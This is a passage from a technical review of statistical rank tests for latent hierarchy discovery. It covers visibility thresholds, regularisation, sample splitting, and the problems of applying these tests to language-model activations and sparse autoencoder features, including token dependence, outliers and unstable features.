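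Another result from Bao and colleagues suggests how to test higher ranks. If r canonical correlations are clearly above the visibility threshold and any others are clearly below it, the (r + 1)-th largest sample correlation behaves like the largest sample correlation between two unrelated sets of variables. An analyst could therefore test whether at most r correlations are visible by comparing the (r + 1)-th sample value with the Tracy–Widom threshold.

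Bao and colleagues instead estimate the number of visible correlations by counting the squared sample correlations that exceed d₊ by at least a small margin, log(log N)/N^(2/3). They tested this method on 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations each, with a true rank of 4 and squared canonical correlations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows how often each method gave the correct number of visible correlations.

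| Variables in the two sets | Visible correlations | Count above the limit | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 4 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| 110 and 55 | 4 | 91% | 49% | 0% |
| 160 and 80 | 4 | 29% | 6% | 0% |
| 260 and 130 | 3 | 94% | 0% | 0% |

In the three larger settings, BIC always chose a rank of 2 or less. AIC increasingly chose ranks that were too high, and in the last setting it always chose 6 or more.

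The 94% in the last row counts as success only because the aim is to find the visible correlations. The true rank is still 4, but the weakest correlation is below the threshold. In a hierarchy search, underestimating the rank this way could cause a false merge. Bao and colleagues know of no generally effective method for detecting correlations below the threshold in high dimensions.

These problems can arise with far fewer variables if the sample is small. Bao and colleagues analysed eight plant species and six soil variables from 45 plots of limestone grassland. The two largest squared sample correlations were 0.829 and 0.520. The upper limit for unrelated sets was 0.533, so they found good evidence only for the first. The classical test with Bartlett's correction would reject a rank of at most 1 with a p-value of about 0.03, because it also uses the four smaller correlations. The true rank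 is unknown, so we can't tell from the data which conclusion is right.

All these results assume independent observations. Bykhovskaya and Gorin extend their theory to cases where either the shared signal or the noise is correlated across observations, but not both.

### Regularisation

Canonical correlation analysis treats every direction within a set equally, which can hide an obvious relationship. Suppose one set consists of 2,048 children of L1 and the other of 2,048 children of L2, with the same link strengths as in the 18-variable example. The canonical correlation between the sets is then almost as high as the correlation between L1 and L2, which is 0.49. With 10,000 observations, that is below the visibility threshold of 0.51. But if the analyst averages the children in each set, about 30 observations are enough to detect the correlation between the two averages with 80% power.

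Averaging works because all the children of L1 vary together, so L1 dominates the variance of its set. Li's test uses this kind of structure. It has three steps:

1. Find the k leading principal components of one set, which are the uncorrelated combinations with the largest variances.
2. Regress the variables in the other set on these components, and compute the covariance matrices of the fitted values and the residuals.
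3. Add a constant λ to the diagonal of the residual matrix, which makes it possible to invert, and compare the two matrices.

The statistic is the sum of the eigenvalues from this comparison when k is small, and the largest eigenvalue when k is large. The test works even if both sets have more variables than observations. According to Li, the earlier method in *Independence test for high dimensional data based on regularized canonical correlation coefficients* (Yang and Pan, 2015) allows this for only one of the sets.

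Regularisation requires an assumption about where the dependence lies. Li assumes that it lies in the leading principal components, so the test could miss a relationship that involves only low-variance combinations of variables. The choice of units also matters, because multiplying one variable by 100 can turn it into the leading component.

Both regularised tests have independence as their null hypothesis, so neither can distinguish rank 1 from rank 2.

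### Splitting the sample

An analyst can test the rank of a large block by reducing it to a few columns and using the ordinary test. Removing columns, or replacing them with linear combinations, cannot increase the population rank, so if the full block has rank at most 1, the smaller one does too. The test keeps its usual error rate if the choice of columns does not depend on the data used for the test.

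But the reduced block can leave out the evidence against a false merge. Suppose a tree built like the 18-variable example has 4,096 measured variables. Only X2, X3, X5 and X6 can show that X1 and X4 have different parents, because M1 separates the pair from all the others. A random choice of 50 columns would include at least one of these four only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% or so of cases, the block has rank 1, and the search would probably merge L1 with L2.

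Choosing the columns most correlated with X1 and X4 would solve this problem, but using the same data for the choice and the test would make the test reject too often. Sample splitting avoids this:

1. On half of the observations, find the ten variables most correlated with X1 and the ten most correlated with X4.
2. On the other half, test the rank of the block between {X1, X4} and those variables, which number at most 20.

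With 5,000 observations in each half, a correlation of 0.49 is much larger than the chance correlations, so the first step would almost certainly select all four siblings. The second step has at most 19 degrees of freedom and plenty of power. The method tests a rank, not just independence, so the search can use it.

Selecting a few columns is less effective when the dependence is spread thinly over thousands of variables. The analyst could instead estimate a regression on one part of the data and test its predictions on the other, but with 4,094 predictors the estimates are very noisy. If 10,000 observations are split equally, a test of a single variable has 80% power only when that variable's population correlation with the best combination of the others is at least about 0.29. Using 7,000 observations for the regression and 3,000 for the test lowers this to about 0.25, but a test that uses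 all 10,000 observations and the exact threshold requires only about 0.17.

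## Applying hierarchy discovery to neural network activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations. If the list has 4,096 coordinates, each token gives one observation of 4,096 measured variables. A hierarchy search on these data would look for a few latent variables that account for many coordinates.

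The coordinates of neural network activations are unlikely to meet the conditions of the identification theorems. Much research on neural networks assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that there are more concepts than coordinates. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with synthetic activations, assigns each concept a random direction. In such data, nearly every coordinate depends on nearly every concept, so no coordinate is a pure child of any concept.

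Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide another set of variables. An SAE converts an activation vector x into a longer list z that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds x as Dz, where the columns of D are directions in activation space. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) describes training as minimising the squared error ‖x − Dz‖² plus a penalty that keeps z sparse. Each entry of z is a feature, which people can often interpret, for example as "legal citation". A search could use these features as measured variables and might find topics or document types above them in the hierarchy.

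In either case, the noise terms of the linear model need a new interpretation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) points out that activations are deterministic, so what a linear equation leaves unexplained is approximation error. The only randomness comes from the choice of texts. The rank theorem requires the approximation errors of different variables to be independent, but nothing guarantees that they are.

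### How much information a token adds

Tokens from one text share a topic, an author and a format, so they are not independent observations. If texts have m tokens each, and any two tokens in a text have correlation ρ, then an average over N tokens is as precise as one over

**N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

independent tokens. With 1,000 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.01, ten million tokens carry about the information of 0.9 million. A test that ignored this would compute a statistic about 11 times too large. With one degree of freedom and a nominal level of 0.05, it would reject a true null hypothesis about 55% of the time.

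A rank test uses covariances, which are averages of products such as X1·X4, so ρ here is the within-text correlation of those products. If two unrelated variables each have a within-text correlation of 0.1, their product has a correlation of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If each has a correlation of 0.3, their product has a correlation of 0.09, and the ten million tokens are equivalent to only about 110,000 independent tokens.

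The problem is probably worse at higher levels. The test of {X1, X2} depends on the noise that remains after L1 cancels. If this noise is independent across tokens, its products with other variables are uncorrelated from token to token, even if the other variables persist. The test of {L1, L2} depends on the noise in L1 and L2, which persists if they represent something like a topic. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level variables stay constant throughout a text. If so, ten million tokens give only 10,000 independent values of such a variable, and a search needs the most data at the upper levels.

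Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the dependence between the activations of the last token in each text and those of earlier tokens, using five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. In the shallowest layers, the correlation disappeared within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it levelled off at a value that persisted across the whole text. This plateau remained when the tokens within each text were shuffled and disappeared when each text's mean was subtracted, so it comes from something that all the tokens in a text share. The plateau grows with depth, so an analyst would have to measure it in the layer of interest.

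SAE features also persist, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that their persistence declines more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. But most runs are short. For the 1,000 most active features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the average run rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones.

An analyst can account for all this by resampling whole texts instead of tokens. Each resample sums the texts' contributions to the covariance block, and the rest of Chen and Fang's bootstrap stays the same.

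Sample splitting must also keep each text in one half, or the halves will not be independent. Neither method helps if the texts are related, for example because they come from the same website. The analyst would then resample websites.

Subtracting each text's mean, which looks like a simpler solution, would delete any latent variable that is constant within a text. Those may be the variables at the top of the hierarchy.

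Tokens at different positions also have different distributions. Lubana and colleagues found that activations need more dimensions later in a text, and that correlations between tokens depend on their positions as well as the distance between them. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of an activation vector, whereas 500 unrelated vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would account for about 12%. If the mean activation changes with position, pooling all positions adds a covariance unrelated to the hierarchy. Cagnetta and Acevedo avoid this by subtracting the mean at each position.

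### Ranks that are only approximately low

With millions of observations, a rank test can detect departures from the linear model that are too small to matter. A leftover canonical correlation of c adds about N·c² to the statistic that Dong and colleagues use, where N is the number of observations. With ten million independent observations, a leftover correlation of 0.001 adds 10, so a test with one degree of freedom would reject about 89% of the time. Dependence between tokens raises the smallest detectable correlation only to about 0.003.

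Language models contain many nonlinear operations, so leftovers of this size are likely almost everywhere. The search would then reject the pairs that belong together, miss the clusters at k = 1 and look for larger covers that do not exist, and more data would make these errors worse.

The correlation allowed by a fixed significance level shrinks as the sample grows, so lowering the level is not a stable solution. Dong, Ng and colleagues used a level of 10⁻¹⁰ on their personality questionnaire, which had nearly 20,000 respondents. For one degree of freedom, that level allows a sample canonical correlation of up to 0.046 at their sample size, but only 0.002 at ten million observations. It is better to state the tolerance directly and test whether the rank is approximately low.

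*Learning multivariate Gaussians with imperfect advice* (2024) defines this kind of test, called a tolerant test, for a different hypothesis, that a covariance matrix is the identity matrix. With high probability, the test should accept when the distance from the hypothesis is below a lower limit and reject when the distance is above an upper limit. Between the limits, it may do either.

For ranks, the lower limit might be a leftover correlation of 0.02 and the upper limit 0.05. With about 12,000 independent observations, a cutoff halfway between them has at most a 5% chance of error in a two-by-two block. To keep the total risk below 5% across the 8.4 million pairs in a layer of 4,096 coordinates, the test would need about 144,000 independent observations. If each token carries an eleventh as much information as an independent observation, that is 1.6 million tokens, which are easy to obtain.

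Justifying the limits is harder because the identification theorems assume exact ranks and do not cover what a search returns when the ranks are only approximate. They would still help if there were a gap between the leftovers from nonlinearity, all below 0.02, and the correlations from real second parents, all above 0.05. All the answers would then match those for a nearby model with exact ranks, and the search would return that model's graph. But no theorem guarantees such a gap, and real signals get weaker at higher latent levels. In the regular tree with links of 0.7 and single surrogates, the correlation that separates a false pair falls to 0.030 at the third latent level. A tolerance of 0.05 would therefore merge different variables there, however large the sample. Averaging all the measured descendants would avoid this in that tree by keeping the correlation above 0.13.

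*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) sets its rank cutoff informally. It accepts a low rank when a score based on singular values exceeds the cutoff, and its experiments try 20 values between 0.97 and 0.999. The paper leaves a test that controls false discoveries to future work.

An analyst can compare corpora to judge whether a leftover correlation matters. If the correlation is 0.02 in one collection of texts and absent in another, a hierarchy meant to describe the model should not depend on it. The analyst can also remove the leftover component from the activations and measure how much the model's predictions change. If they hardly change, ignoring the component is reasonable. Finally, the analyst should run the search at several tolerances, since a cluster that appears only between 0.030 and 0.035 is weak evidence of real structure.

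### Millions of pairs and billions of triples

The search tests pairs for a single latent parent and triples for two. The table counts the subsets in the first round alone.

| Measured variables | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 18, as in the example | 153 | 816 |
| 240, the largest questionnaire in the RLCD comparison | 28,680 | 2.3 million |
| 4,096 coordinates | 8.4 million | 11.4 billion |
| 131,072 SAE features | 8.6 billion | 375 trillion |

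At a million tests per second, testing every triple would take about three hours for 4,096 coordinates and about 12 years for 131,072 features. Testing every set of four would take about four and a half months even for the coordinates.

The number of tests also makes the merging rule dangerous. Suppose the 4,096 variables form about 1,365 clusters of three, and false acceptances fall at random among pairs of variables from different clusters. In a random graph, one giant connected group starts to form once the number of links exceeds half the number of points. With clusters as points and false acceptances as links, that takes about 683 false acceptances, or one in every 12,000 tests. Beyond this rate, the search would put a growing share of the variables under a single parent.

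A first pass could reduce the number of tests by keeping only each variable's 20 strongest correlations, which leaves at most 82,000 pairs. This works if siblings are more strongly correlated with each other than with other variables, as they are in the 18-variable example. The first pass could miss a sibling with a weak loading.

### Outliers, zeros and unstable features

Some activations are much larger than the rest. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition of a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), extreme values occur mainly in a few fixed coordinates, and they appear mostly at the first token of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops.

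A few such tokens can dominate a covariance. Suppose the first token of every 1,000-token text lies 100 standard deviations from the mean in two otherwise unrelated coordinates. This adds 0.001 × 100 × 100 = 10 to their covariance and to each variance, which was 1 before. Their correlation rises from 0 to 10/11, or 0.91. The outlier tokens affect a rank test in the same way as an additional latent parent of every coordinate they affect, so a pair with one true parent would usually have rank 2.

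The problem is more severe in some models than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with large values in the middle layers, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers.

Cagnetta and Acevedo exclude these tokens from one of their measurements by dropping any token whose squared length is more than 20 times the layer's median, which removes less than 1% of tokens. A rank test could use the same rule, although it is a form of selection and could change some ranks. Cagnetta and Acevedo also clip extreme values in their correlation measurements. Clipping made little difference to those correlations, but it is a nonlinear transformation, so an analyst would need to check its effect on ranks separately.

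Other irregularities matter less for the ordinary rank test. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes coordinates in the last layer that are extreme for most inputs. If such a coordinate is large but nearly constant, subtracting its mean removes most of the problem. Coordinates also differ greatly in scale, which affects the regularised tests for high-dimensional data but not canonical correlations. In the feed-forward layers that *Less is MoE* (2026) studied, the average absolute activation has a median of 0.17 across coordinates and a 99th percentile of 1.17. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) found that the concentration of large values in a few coordinates can differ by orders of magnitude between architectures.

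A different problem arises with SAE features, which are nearly always zero. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that even the 1,000 most active features in a layer of Gemma 2 2B were active on only 3% to 7% of tokens on average. Rarer features give very little information about one another. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in 1,000 are both active on about ten tokens in ten million, and all ten could come from a single unusual text.

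The zeros also distort the relations between features. Some SAEs set every value below a threshold to zero, which can raise a rank in the same way as discretisation. Others keep only the k largest values for each token, so whether a feature is active depends on how strong the other features are. This creates dependence between features that have no common cause.

Retraining an SAE can change the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initialization. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. A cluster of three features from one run might therefore have no counterpart in another.

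Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unstable features contribute little individually, but together reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur. This suits rank tests, because invertible linear combinations leave the rank of a block unchanged. An analyst could therefore group the features that span a stable subspace and test the rank of the blocks between whole groups. The invariance would hold only approximately, because SAE features are not linear functions of the activations.

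### Attempts on language models

The closest attempt to fit a latent causal model to activations is *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Its model treats the activations at each token as a linear mixture of latent concepts. Each concept is a weighted sum of concepts at earlier tokens, other concepts at the same token and independent noise. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus penalties that favour small noise terms and few links between concepts.

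On synthetic data with up to 1,024 dimensions and 50 million samples, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. In a smaller synthetic example, the method also recovered the links. Of two earlier methods, one ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and the other could not go beyond 16.

Song and colleagues then trained the model on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They looked for a known pattern in legal texts, where "APPEALS" often comes before "AFFIRMED". The coefficient for this relation was 19.95 times the standard deviation of all the coefficients, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. However, the penalty on links tends to produce high scores. If 1% of the coefficients were equal and the rest were zero, each non-zero coefficient would score about 10, whether or not it was correct.

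The other relations from real text, such as a link from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them, are plausible, but there is no true graph to compare them with. The main examples use 3,072 concepts for 768 coordinates, whereas the identification theorem assumes an invertible mixture. The model also has only one level of latent variables, so it does not look for a hierarchy.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, look for levels of features, from broad to specific. A set of features can be the parents of a child feature if they are nearly always active when the child is, if together they resemble the child, and if the child still improves the reconstruction once they are included. They judge each condition by fixed thresholds. In a toy model with a known graph, their method recovered every parent set correctly. On real activations, they evaluate reliability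 on new data, the meaning of the relations and the effects of interventions.

The parents in this method are SAE features, so it does not infer unmeasured variables. It also retrains the SAE to fit the graph it has found, then finds the graph again. The retraining partly causes any agreement between the two, so that agreement is weak evidence that the relations existed before the retraining.

Two other studies learn smaller or simpler graphs. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) learns links between sparse features and evaluates them by intervention. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) infers three latent variables from language models: the background, condition and ending of a story. It compares the learned graph with a three-link graph based on common sense and calls for a broader evaluation.

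None of these studies tests a hierarchy of latent variables recovered from a language model against a known one. Zhang and colleagues mention features inside a network as an example of latent variables, but applied RLCD only to questionnaires.

### Planting a known hierarchy

A feasible next step is to create synthetic activations with a known hierarchy and measure how much of it a search recovers. *SynthSAEBench* provides much of what this requires. It selects the active features using correlated normal variables, draws a positive strength for each, and adds up the corresponding directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the largest published SynthSAEBench model as having 16,384 features, only some of which belong to a four-level hierarchy.

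The benchmark's scores measure how well an SAE recovers individual features, not the relations between them. Its upper levels also consist of features that appear in the activations, whereas a test of latent-variable discovery needs parents that do not. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Generate a tree of latent variables with known links. Keep the top ones constant within each text and let the lower ones change more often.
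2. Let only the lowest latent variables influence the features. Set weak features to zero, mix the rest into activations and add a few outlier tokens.
3. Run the same search on the true features, on features from a trained SAE and on the raw coordinates.
4. Vary the number of texts, the tokens per text, the depth of the tree and the tolerance.
5. Repeat everything with no hierarchy.

The third step would show where errors arise. If the search succeeds on the true features but fails on the SAE features, the errors come from the SAE, and better rank tests would not fix them. In the last step, every cluster the search reports is false.

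Each level needs its own score, because high accuracy at the bottom can hide failure at the top, as it did in the simulated trees of Huang and colleagues. For each level, the analyst should count exact clusters, false merges and missed clusters separately, and should count extra latent variables as errors. False merges that disappear with more texts come from low power, while those that remain suggest that the tolerance is too high. Missed clusters that become more common with more texts suggest that the tolerance is too low.

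A harder version would use a real network trained on data with a known hierarchy. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer on strings of 32 symbols from a five-level tree. They then regressed the activations on the true values of all 63 nodes to find out what they encode. After every second symbol, the parent of the latest pair accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the first layer. After every fourth symbol, the grandparent accounted for 70% to 99% of the variance in the second layer. The root accounted for at most 2.2% of the variance in any layer.

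The regression required the true latent values, so it was not a discovery method. A search that used only the activations could be scored against the same tree. However, each node has 32 possible values, so when one node separates two sets of variables, the block between them can have a rank of up to 31. To find that node as a cover, the rank-based search would have to test subsets of 32 variables, which cannot be enumerated even in a small network. Nodes with two values would need only a rank of 1, so they would be a more practical place to start.
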